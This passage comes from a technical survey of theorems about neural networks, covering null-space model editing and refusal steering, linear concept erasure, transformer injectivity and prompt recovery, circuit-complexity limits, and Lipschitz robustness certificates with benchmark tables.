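| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

AlphaEdit lasts far longer than MEMIT on GPT-J but collapses sooner than MEMIT on Llama 3. The same theorem applies to both models, so it doesn't help predict this difference. BetaEdit holds up on both models by trying to keep leakage small instead of assuming it is zero.

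### Steering that should leave benign prompts alone

The same projector appears in a safety method. Adding a certain vector r, the refusal direction, to a model's activations makes it refuse requests. If one adds r on every prompt, the model also refuses harmless ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead add a vector that depends on the activation h:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ sets the strength. They collect the last-token activations of many benign prompts in a matrix H_b and use a projector to impose ΔH_b = 0. Within that constraint, they fit Δ so that it turns the activations of malicious prompts into r.

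If the constraint held exactly, steering at any strength λ would leave every sampled benign activation, and every weighted sum of them, unchanged. In practice, Sheng and colleagues describe the benign activations as "nearly unaffected", and any remaining change grows in proportion to λ. In their plots, benign activations stay largely in place as λ increases, while malicious ones move toward refusal. AlphaSteer induced refusals on a range of jailbreak attacks more reliably than earlier steering methods did, and the model largely kept its performance on ordinary tasks. These results are evidence about the prompts they tested, and the theorem does not extend them to benign prompts whose activations lie outside the span of the sample.

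Because Δ is linear, it also fails to steer any malicious prompt whose activation is a weighted sum of benign ones. If the benign sample spans the whole activation space, an exact constraint forces Δ = 0 and the method never steers anything. A larger sample covers more harmless prompts but leaves fewer directions for steering harmful ones, as with K₀ in AlphaEdit.

### Concept removal and linear guardedness

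The premise is easy to satisfy when we delete a concept from a representation. The aim is to edit a vector x so that a classifier can no longer predict a label z, such as a person's gender, from it. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) say that x linearly guards z if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor b + Wx achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is one such loss.

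They prove that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average prediction (Jensen's inequality). For a linear predictor, the average prediction for a class is the prediction at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, the predictor does no better than one that always outputs the constant b + W times the common mean.

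The class means are equal exactly when x and z have zero covariance. An edit of the form Px + b therefore guards z exactly when PΣ = 0, where Σ is the matrix of these covariances. AlphaEdit's condition PK₀ = 0 has the same form, but K₀ has 100,000 columns and Σ has only one per class. LEACE is the edit that satisfies PΣ = 0 while changing the representation as little as possible on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two classes.

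The guarantee held in practice when *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. Before the edit, a linear probe explained 90% of the measure's variance on held-out data. A new probe trained on the edited vectors explained none. The guarantee covered only the average of the token vectors, which the probes took as input, and not the individual tokens.

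Even when x linearly guards a class, a threshold on x can predict the class better than chance. Suppose x is a single number that is always 0 for class A, and for class B is −1 with probability 75% and 3 otherwise. Both classes have a mean of 0, so x linearly guards the class, and a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns to ignore x. Yet the rule "B if x is below −0.5" is right 87.5% of the time when the classes are equally common. The theorem does not apply to accuracy because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks members of one class above the other.

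The next layer of a network can undo the erasure completely. Two neurons can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, which is 0 for class A and at least 1 for class B, so a linear classifier on |x| can always tell the classes apart. Even the predictions of a linear classifier for some other task can reveal the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that a two-class model's predictions reveal nothing about the erased concept under certain assumptions, but that the predictions of a model with more classes can reveal it entirely. The example here violates the assumptions of the two-class result. It also shows how a model with three classes, for negative, near-zero and positive x, can reveal the concept, since the model predicts near-zero for every input from A and one of the other two classes for every input from B.

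*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of recovery in DINOv2, a real image model, using pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. LEACE makes the class means equal but does not constrain the covariance of the activations, so it could leave information about the erased concept there. A quadratic probe, which also uses squares and products of the activations, recovered that information.

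Belrose and colleagues propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer of a network in turn. This prevents a linear readout of the concept at each layer, but the nonlinear parts in between still receive any information about the concept that the class means do not capture.

Linear guardedness over a whole dataset can fail within a subgroup. Suppose a representation separates men from women in one direction among nurses and in the opposite direction among surgeons. If these differences cancel in the overall means, LEACE removes nothing, and a linear probe trained only on nurses still recovers gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this global guarantee from one that holds within each class of the task.

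Methods that aim to prevent nonlinear recovery of a concept rely more on tests. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its edited representations of short biographies with three kinds of nonlinear probe. The probes identified gender with 54.3–56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender, and could still identify the person's profession about 74% of the time. The paper warns that one family of probes may miss what another detects. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which removes whole dimensions, the concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remained. Removing every dimension would guarantee erasure against any probe, but it would also remove all other information.

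## Theorems that hold for a whole architecture

The null-space arguments all start from a particular model's weights or data. Other theorems hold for every choice of weights that an architecture allows, or for almost every choice. We can apply them to a trained model knowing only its architecture, but they also hold for untrained models and can rule out only properties that almost no weights would produce.

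### Universal approximation

The best-known theorem of this kind is about MLPs. For every continuous function g on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and every error ε > 0, some ReLU network with one hidden layer stays within ε of g on the whole set.

With one input, we can approximate g by adding scaled and shifted copies of the two-neuron network f from the first section. The function 10·f(x) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.1 and then stays at 1. Twenty such ramps, placed end to end, cover the range from −1 to 1. With the right heights and an added constant, their sum equals g at 21 evenly spaced points and is linear between them. If g has a Lipschitz constant of L, the error is at most 0.05L, and narrower ramps reduce it.

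In this theorem, g is chosen first, and the network can then be as wide as necessary. So if we know only that an MLP of some width computes a function, that function could still be within ε of any given continuous function. The theorem also doesn't imply that training would find the right weights.

Fixing a network's width excludes some functions. With one input and a single hidden layer of N ReLU neurons, the slope can change only where a neuron switches on or off, so the graph has at most N + 1 straight pieces. A two-neuron network therefore cannot follow a wave with ten peaks, whatever its weights. But the maximum number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so for a network of practical size this limit rules out little that anyone would ask about.

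### Injectivity of language models

Universal approximation theorems also exist for transformers, and they suggest that a transformer could map many different prompts to almost the same vector. But exact collisions are extremely rare, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem has four premises:

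- The model is a transformer of the usual text-generating kind, with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near each point it equals a convergent power series.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

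Then, with probability 1, any two different prompts give different final-layer vectors at their last tokens. The proof goes as follows:

1. Sums, products, quotients and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, so the whole transformer is a real-analytic function of its weights θ.
2. For two prompts s and s′, let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², where r is the last token's final vector. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0.
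3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, much as a polynomial that is not constantly zero has finitely many roots.
4. To rule out the first case, one example of weights with h(θ) > 0 is enough. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, let the final vector depend only on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, make one attention head look almost entirely at the first difference.
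5. Random initial weights land in a set of volume zero with probability 0. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, this covers all pairs at once.
6. A gradient descent step is also a real-analytic map, and it cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero. The weights therefore still avoid collisions after training.

The argument fails for ReLU, which has a kink at 0. In the two-neuron network, f(−1) and f(−0.5) are both 0, and they stay 0 if we change the weights and biases slightly. The weights that cause this collision therefore fill a region of positive volume. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is smooth and satisfies the premise. The theorem also doesn't cover weights that someone sets by hand. For example, if someone gives two tokens the same embedding vector, the tokens are interchangeable in every prompt.

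### Collision tests and prompt recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code, which make about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if its vectors were less than 10^-6 apart, and found none in any layer of any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 1B, and none of them collided.

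The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the hidden states (the residual-stream vectors) of one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then repeats this for each later position, using the tokens already found. The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size, and a gradient-based search usually finds the right token much sooner. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order.

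But SIPIT needs the state at every position, while the theorem concerns only the state at the last position. At each step, the algorithm has already recovered the earlier tokens and has to identify only the next one. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single final vector to future work.

### How much information a hidden state holds

The theorem gives no lower bound on the distance between two states, so a model whose states for two prompts differ by 10^-100 satisfies it. SIPIT provably tolerates noise smaller than half the gap between the states of competing tokens, but that gap has to be measured. An injective function can be within ε of a constant function, so injectivity does not limit how similarly a model treats two prompts.

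Finite precision causes a harder problem. GPT-2 Small can read 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 2^15,992 full-length prompts. Its final vector has 768 entries, so at 16 bits per entry there are at most 2^12,288 possible vectors, and some prompts must share one. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but in exact arithmetic the theorem holds for them too. With 32 bits per entry there would be enough vectors for every prompt, but this would not prove that the rounded vectors are all different. In the experiments, storing the weights of several models with 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions among the tested prompts.

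"Invertible" has several meanings. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) defines a strict sense, in which the function is one-to-one and reaches every possible output. A much weaker sense requires only that a finite set of inputs all have different outputs. Almost any language model meets this weaker requirement. In a third sense, a model is invertible only if someone can find an inverse with a realistic amount of computation, which Badger sets at about 96 hours on one V100 graphics processor.

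Ordinary language models do badly by that third standard. Badger froze a small transformer trained to predict the next token, then trained a second network to reconstruct inputs of up to 512 tokens from the last token's final vector. The second network got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% when the first transformer was untrained and 33.5% when it had been trained to reproduce its input. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make a model keep the rest in an accessible form. A better decoder might recover more, but an injectivity proof does not show how to build one.

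Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information in a hidden state, the information is still there. In exact arithmetic this is right, and it rules out the claim that such a model has completely discarded part of its prompt. But it also makes it nearly uninformative to say that a state contains some piece of information, because the state determines every property of the prompt, including whether it has an odd number of commas. To learn what the model uses, one has to ask how easily later layers can read the information. For privacy, the experiments matter more than the theorem, because they show that someone who obtains the states at every position can often recover the text.

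### Rank collapse in pure attention

Injectivity compares different prompts. Rank collapse concerns the tokens within one prompt, and seems to imply that a deep transformer can't tell them apart.

In pure attention, a weighted average replaces each token's vector, and averaging pulls things together. Suppose two tokens have the values a and b, and each gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. The new difference is

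(0.6a + 0.4b) − (0.4a + 0.6b) = 0.2(a − b).

After ten such layers, the difference is a ten-millionth of its original size. When all the token vectors are equal, the matrix with them as rows has rank at most 1, hence the name.

Real attention weights depend on the vectors, which makes the collapse faster. Write the vector of token i as m + rᵢ, where m is common to all tokens and the deviations rᵢ have a small size ε. The attention score between tokens i and j is (m + rᵢ)ᵀM(m + rⱼ) for some matrix M. Adding a term that is the same for all j doesn't change the softmax, so only mᵀMrⱼ and rᵢᵀMrⱼ matter. The first is the same for every i, and the second is of order ε². Two tokens therefore have attention weights that differ only by order ε², and these weights average vectors that differ only by order ε. The tokens' outputs differ by at most cε³, where c depends on the network's weights.

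If c = 1 and ε starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 10^-8. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Dong and colleagues for this doubly exponential decay in stacks of pure attention. But if cε² is greater than 1, the bound grows with each layer and rules nothing out. An MLP between the attention layers can multiply the differences between tokens by up to its Lipschitz constant, but it cannot separate tokens that have become identical.

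The derivation also assumes that every token can attend to every other, but in GPT-2 the first token can attend only to itself. If the second token puts half its attention weight on the first, the difference between them only halves in each layer.

The theorem's most important premise is that the network has no skip connections. A real transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. In the two-token example, the difference therefore grows from a − b to (a − b) + 0.2(a − b) = 1.2(a − b). No collapse theorem can hold for all weights of such an architecture, because a model whose layers all output zero leaves every token vector unchanged. The theorem is vacuous for GPT-2, though it helps explain why designers keep skip connections.

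A weaker form of collapse can still occur with a skip connection. In the example with the skip connection, each layer doubles the average of a and b but multiplies their difference by only 1.2, so the difference shrinks by 40% relative to the average. Layer normalization removes the overall scale, so later layers may receive nearly identical vectors. Whether this happens depends on the trained weights, because reversing the sign of the attention output cancels the average to 0 and leaves 80% of the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances between prompts in GPT-2 Small typically grew with depth, but they compared the last tokens of different prompts, not tokens within one prompt.

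### What a single pass cannot compute

Complexity theory gives limits that hold for real transformers, skip connections included. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why Boolean circuits are a natural comparison. A circuit is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. Like a circuit of fixed depth, a transformer does a lot of work in parallel in a fixed number of layers.

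*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) describes Merrill and Sabharwal's result that a transformer whose numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, whatever its weights. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and all but NOT can take any number of inputs. The result holds because a layer mainly multiplies short numbers and adds up many of them. Majority gates can do both in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed total circuit depth.

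According to *LED* (2026), the limit drops to AC⁰ if the precision stays constant as n grows. This rules out parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, because theorists proved in the 1980s that parity lies outside AC⁰. With log n bits of precision, the limit no longer rules out parity, because majority gates can compute it.

Most of the other exclusions rest on an unproved assumption. One concerns the problem of finding the final order of five cups after a given list of n swaps. This is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, the class for circuits whose depth grows like log n and whose gates have at most two inputs. If TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. The theorem therefore rules out tracking the cups in a single pass for every n only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is widely believed.

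The AI-produced proofs of 2026 do not seem to have settled this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results as of October 7, has no such separation among its headings on theoretical computer science. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a similar separation for circuits that only add and multiply. But such circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

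Conjectures of this kind can also turn out to be false. Many hardness results assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted it in October. Limits derived from the hypothesis lost their support, but the proof that a single pass lies in TC⁰ is unaffected because it never depended on the hypothesis.

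Even with log n bits of precision, some problems can be ruled out without relying on an unproven conjecture. A computer with memory of order log n can simulate the circuits in Merrill and Sabharwal's result. A classical theorem shows that this is too little memory to decide whether a logical formula with alternating "for all" and "there exists" is true. But few people would have expected a language model to decide that in one pass.

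All these limits apply to a single set of weights that has to work for every input length. At any fixed length, a large enough constant-depth circuit can compute any function by listing the inputs it accepts. Membership in TC⁰ therefore rules out no function for a model restricted to 1,024 tokens, unless the number of gates is also limited. It also doesn't rule out that the model gets most inputs right. It does suggest that a model that tracks the cups through 20 swaps may fail on a much longer list of swaps.

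### How written-out reasoning lifts the limit

A model that writes intermediate steps reads them back as input, so the total depth of its computation grows with the number of steps. It can track the cups by writing down their order after every swap, so that each step requires only the previous order and one new swap.

The limits depend on the number of steps. *LED* notes that they remain TC⁰ and AC⁰ when the number of steps is on the order of log n. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) attributes this result to Merrill and Sabharwal. Like universal approximation, it shows that suitable weights exist for each problem, but not that training finds them.

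The upper limit, P, applies to any program that runs for a polynomial number of steps, so it is not specific to transformers. It excludes problems such as finding the largest group of mutual friends in a social network if and only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproven. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow points out that proving P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails at such a problem, and sees no good approach to doing so.

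## Lipschitz bounds

How sharply a trained model reacts to a small change in its input depends on the weights, so the architecture alone cannot settle it. A Lipschitz bound limits that reaction, and anyone who has the weights can compute one quickly. A function F has Lipschitz bound L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector unless stated otherwise. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant.

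### Multiplying the layers' norms

The standard bound comes from treating each layer separately:

1. In a linear layer Wx + b, the bias cancels when we subtract one output from another. The outputs are therefore at most ‖W‖ times as far apart as the inputs, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W.
2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its factor is at most 1.
3. When one layer feeds into the next, the factors multiply. A network with weight matrices W₁ to W_k therefore has L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

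In the two-neuron network f, the first matrix is the column (1, 1), which turns a step of 1 into a vector of length √2, so its spectral norm is √2. The output row (1, −1) has the same spectral norm. The product bound is therefore √2 · √2 = 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant of 1.

### From a bound to a certified radius

For a classifier, what matters is how far an input can move before the predicted class changes. Let the margin M be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If the input moves a distance δ, the vector of logits moves at most Lδ. The gap between two logits shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, Lδ/√2 each, so it shrinks by at most √2Lδ. The predicted class therefore cannot change while

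δ < M / (√2 L).

With a margin of 5 and L = 10, this certified radius is about 0.35. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses how little computation this certificate takes. Once L is known, it requires only a single run of the model, because the margin is already in the output. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within this radius, so a confidently wrong prediction stays wrong there too.

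L means little without the margin. Dividing all the logits by L gives any classifier a Lipschitz bound of 1, but it also divides the margin by L, so the radius stays the same.

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so every prediction without a tie has a positive certified radius. The certificate is vacuous when no other possible input lies within that radius. Digital images usually store each pixel value in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a radius smaller than 1/255 covers only the image itself.

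### Why the product is too large

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the formula for the network's slope at an input x:

W_k D_{k−1} W_{k−1} … D₁ W₁.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU neuron that is on at x and a 0 for every one that is off. The network reaches the product bound only if W₁ maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that W₂ stretches most, and so on through all the layers, with no loss at the neurons in between. In f, by contrast, the first matrix maps every input step to a multiple of (1, 1), which is in the null space of the output row, so the slope is 0 when both neurons are on. The slope reaches 1 only where the second neuron is off.

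The product bound also depends on which weights we use to represent the function. Multiplying the first neuron's input weight by 100 and its output weight by 0.01 leaves f unchanged but raises the product bound from 2 to about 100. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large product bound. They also give an example with a dead neuron, where y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound from x to z is a million, but z is always 0.

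One remedy is to take the steepest slope over every on/off pattern in the formula, but n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10^30 for 100 neurons. Even this maximum can be too high, because the biases may make some patterns impossible. With both biases at 0, for example, the neurons of f would always switch together and cancel, but the maximum would still be 1. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

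### Tighter bounds and what they cost

One improvement writes each D as ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix and the diagonal entries of Z lie between −1 and 1. The slope of f becomes

½ W₂W₁ + ½ W₂ZW₁.

The first term is 0 because the two matrices cancel, and the second is at most ½ · √2 · √2 = 1, so the bound is exact. Pintore and Després credit this method to Combettes and Pesquet. The number of terms doubles with every hidden layer.

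Semidefinite methods use another property of ReLU. If a neuron's input changes by p, its output changes by some q with the same sign and no greater size, so q(q − p) ≤ 0. The method multiplies each neuron's inequality by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and searches for the smallest L that the sum implies. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve reliably but slowly. The method also gives exactly 1 for f.

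Kuang and colleagues compared Lipschitz bounds and their computing times on a three-layer network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE, a fast semidefinite method, lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. When they instead kept the product bound and searched for the best way to rescale the neurons, as in the example with the factor of 100, they got 21.94 in 31 seconds. That is more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

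Semidefinite methods of this kind ignore the biases, so their bounds have to cover the worst possible ones. For f with both biases at 0, they would still give a bound of 1, although the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues prove that the overestimate can grow in proportion to a layer's width. Because this can happen at every layer, the overestimate can grow exponentially with depth.

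Local methods do use the biases. They bound the slope only within a ball around one input, where many neurons cannot switch. For f, both neurons are on from 0.2 to 0.8, so the local constant there is 0 and the output does not change within that range. Local methods need a new calculation for every input, because they first use interval or linear bounds to find the range of each neuron over the ball. As the ball grows, more neurons can switch and the advantage shrinks. The certified radius also cannot exceed the radius of the ball.

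### Measured gaps on trained networks

Bose (2022), in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, compared these bounds with observed behaviour on an MNIST network with 96.9% accuracy. The product bound was 998 and a semidefinite bound was 407. Across pairs of test images, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 28. With a margin of 10, these three values would give radii of 0.007, 0.017 and 0.25, but only the first two would be certified. For a CIFAR-10 network, the product bound was 727 and the largest ratio was 19. Bose did not have the computing resources to calculate a semidefinite bound for that network.

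The true Lipschitz constant of the MNIST network is between 28 and 407. For two distant images, the change in output divided by the distance between them is the average slope along the line connecting them, so it can be small even if the function is steep over a short stretch. For f, the inputs −1 and 1 give a ratio of only 0.05.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the slope at individual inputs instead. They first trained a small classifier with two input dimensions, few enough to sample densely. The steepest slope at a training point was 136, the steepest among a million points across the region was 144, and the product bound was 389. The training points gave a good estimate of the steepest slope in the region because the decision boundary, where the function changes fastest, ran close to them.

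The product bound exceeded the steepest observed slope by about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photographs. Even before training, the bound was around 10^27. Khromov and Singh also looked for steeper spots in the smaller ResNet18 by blending the images with the steepest slopes, but the slopes increased by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the product bound is far too high, but inputs to ResNet50 have 150,528 dimensions, and no sample can rule out a steep region elsewhere.

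Training with semidefinite constraints lowers the bounds, but not always enough to make them informative. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), one such method reduced the bound for a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, the lowest bound in the comparison was still about 52,500. At that bound, a margin of 10 would give a radius of 0.00013, which is vacuous for stored images.

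### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The product bound does not exist for a standard transformer. Its attention weights depend on the inputs, so the slope of an attention layer can grow with the size of the inputs.

Suppose each token is a single number and the attention score between two tokens is their product. Two earlier tokens have the values R and −R, and the last token has the value t. At t = 0, the last token's three scores are all 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. If t increases slightly, weight shifts from −R to R, and the output rises with a slope of (2R² + 1)/3. The slope is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant L works for every R. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for dot-product self-attention in general.

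In a language model, the token vectors come from a finite table, so their size is bounded. Layer normalization also limits the size of each attention layer's input. But it divides by the standard deviation, so it magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is close to 0. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to keep this magnification finite. With GPT-2's constant of 10^-5, a single normalization layer can still magnify differences by a factor of about 316.

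Several changes give attention a Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* replaces the dot product of a query and a key, the two vectors that attention compares, with their negative squared distance. This works if the same matrix produces the queries and keys, but *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that sharing the matrix makes the model worse. LipsFormer instead scales the vectors to a fixed length before comparing them, with a small constant to avoid dividing by 0.

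Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design attention as a gradient descent step on a convex function. If the step is short enough, it never moves two query tokens with the same context further apart. The paper proves that such transformers can approximate any single-output function that has this property and is also Lipschitz in the context. Like universal approximation, this result only shows that a suitable transformer exists.

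### Transformers trained with a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a finite bound throughout training. They made four main changes to the usual design:

- They removed layer normalization.
- They divided the attention scores by the dimension d of the queries and keys instead of √d. Attention then has a Lipschitz bound of 1 as long as its inputs have a size of at most 1.
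- They replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average of x and block(x). In the usual form, even a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double the bound at every layer.
- After each training step, they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen maximum.

A token's vector is measured by the root mean square of its entries, and a whole text by its largest token. The calculation first bounds the size of the activations at each layer. It then bounds each block's stretching factor, which for attention depends on those sizes, and combines the factors from layer to layer.

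A model with about 2 million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

On web text, with 145 million weights, the bound and the accuracy conflicted:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
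|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The model in the last row needed four times as much training text as the baseline to match it. It has 24 places where a block's output joins the residual stream, so the bound grows by an average factor of 10^11 at each. The calculation must allow for the largest activations that the weight norms permit at every layer, but no activation exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case.

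With L = 10^264 and a margin of 10, the certified radius is

10 / (√2 · 10^264) ≈ 7 × 10^-264.

(Converting between their measure of size and ordinary length would change this by a factor of a few hundred, which makes no difference here.) Two different numbers in the common 32-bit format are at least 10^-45 apart, so the ball contains no other input that the computer could represent in that format. The certificate therefore shows only that the same input gives the same output.

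The bound of 10 is informative by comparison because it excludes most of the functions a transformer could compute. But it still applies to distances between token vectors, and Casadio and colleagues found that a small ball around a sentence may contain no other sentence. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative for text classifiers that measures distance in edits, so a certificate covers every text within a certain number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

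### Image classifiers built to be 1-Lipschitz

The best certificates come from image classifiers whose designers fix the Lipschitz constant at 1 before training. Most of these networks rely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so all their singular values are 1. The product bound is loose mainly when the directions that successive layers stretch most don't line up. Orthogonal matrices remove this problem because they don't stretch any direction more than another.

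Designers have several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. A penalty makes it only approximately orthogonal. They can also train an unconstrained matrix θ and use as weights exp(θ − θᵀ), a matrix that is orthogonal for any θ. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) adjusts the orthogonal matrix directly, with steps that keep it orthogonal. The network moves information across the image by shifting some channels by one position. This shift also preserves length. In place of ReLU, the network takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the others unchanged.

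A Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies only a tiny radius if the margins are tiny, so training also has to enlarge them. Certifying a radius ε with L = 1 requires a margin above √2ε, and the training loss penalizes smaller margins. Brau and colleagues compare a 1-Lipschitz network trained this way with an ordinary ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

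The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading model from the previous year, described in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). "Extra data" means training images produced by a generative model. All scores are percentages.

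| Dataset and model | Extra data | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet, BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – | – |
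| ImageNet, LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for radius 1 | no | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

These guarantees are informative because each covers a huge number of untested images, but the radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel, or about 0.65 steps in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, even a radius of 1 allows only about 0.66 steps per value if the change is spread evenly.

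The certificates also depend on the distance measure. An attacker who may change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps can move it 1.74 in Euclidean distance, far outside the certified balls. Under such attacks, the accuracy of the BRONet model trained without extra data fell to 21.0%.

Ordinary classifiers reach well over 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and over 75% on ImageNet, so certification lowers accuracy by a few points on CIFAR-10 and about 20 or more on ImageNet. Accuracy falls when training has to produce large margins as well as a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constant alone doesn't lower accuracy, since rescaling the logits achieves it without changing any prediction. When Hu and colleagues trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.0% to 41.0%. AOL, a 2022 method, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, more than either model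 without extra data, but its ordinary accuracy is 71.6%.

Larger models reach higher certified accuracy. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% at radius 1.

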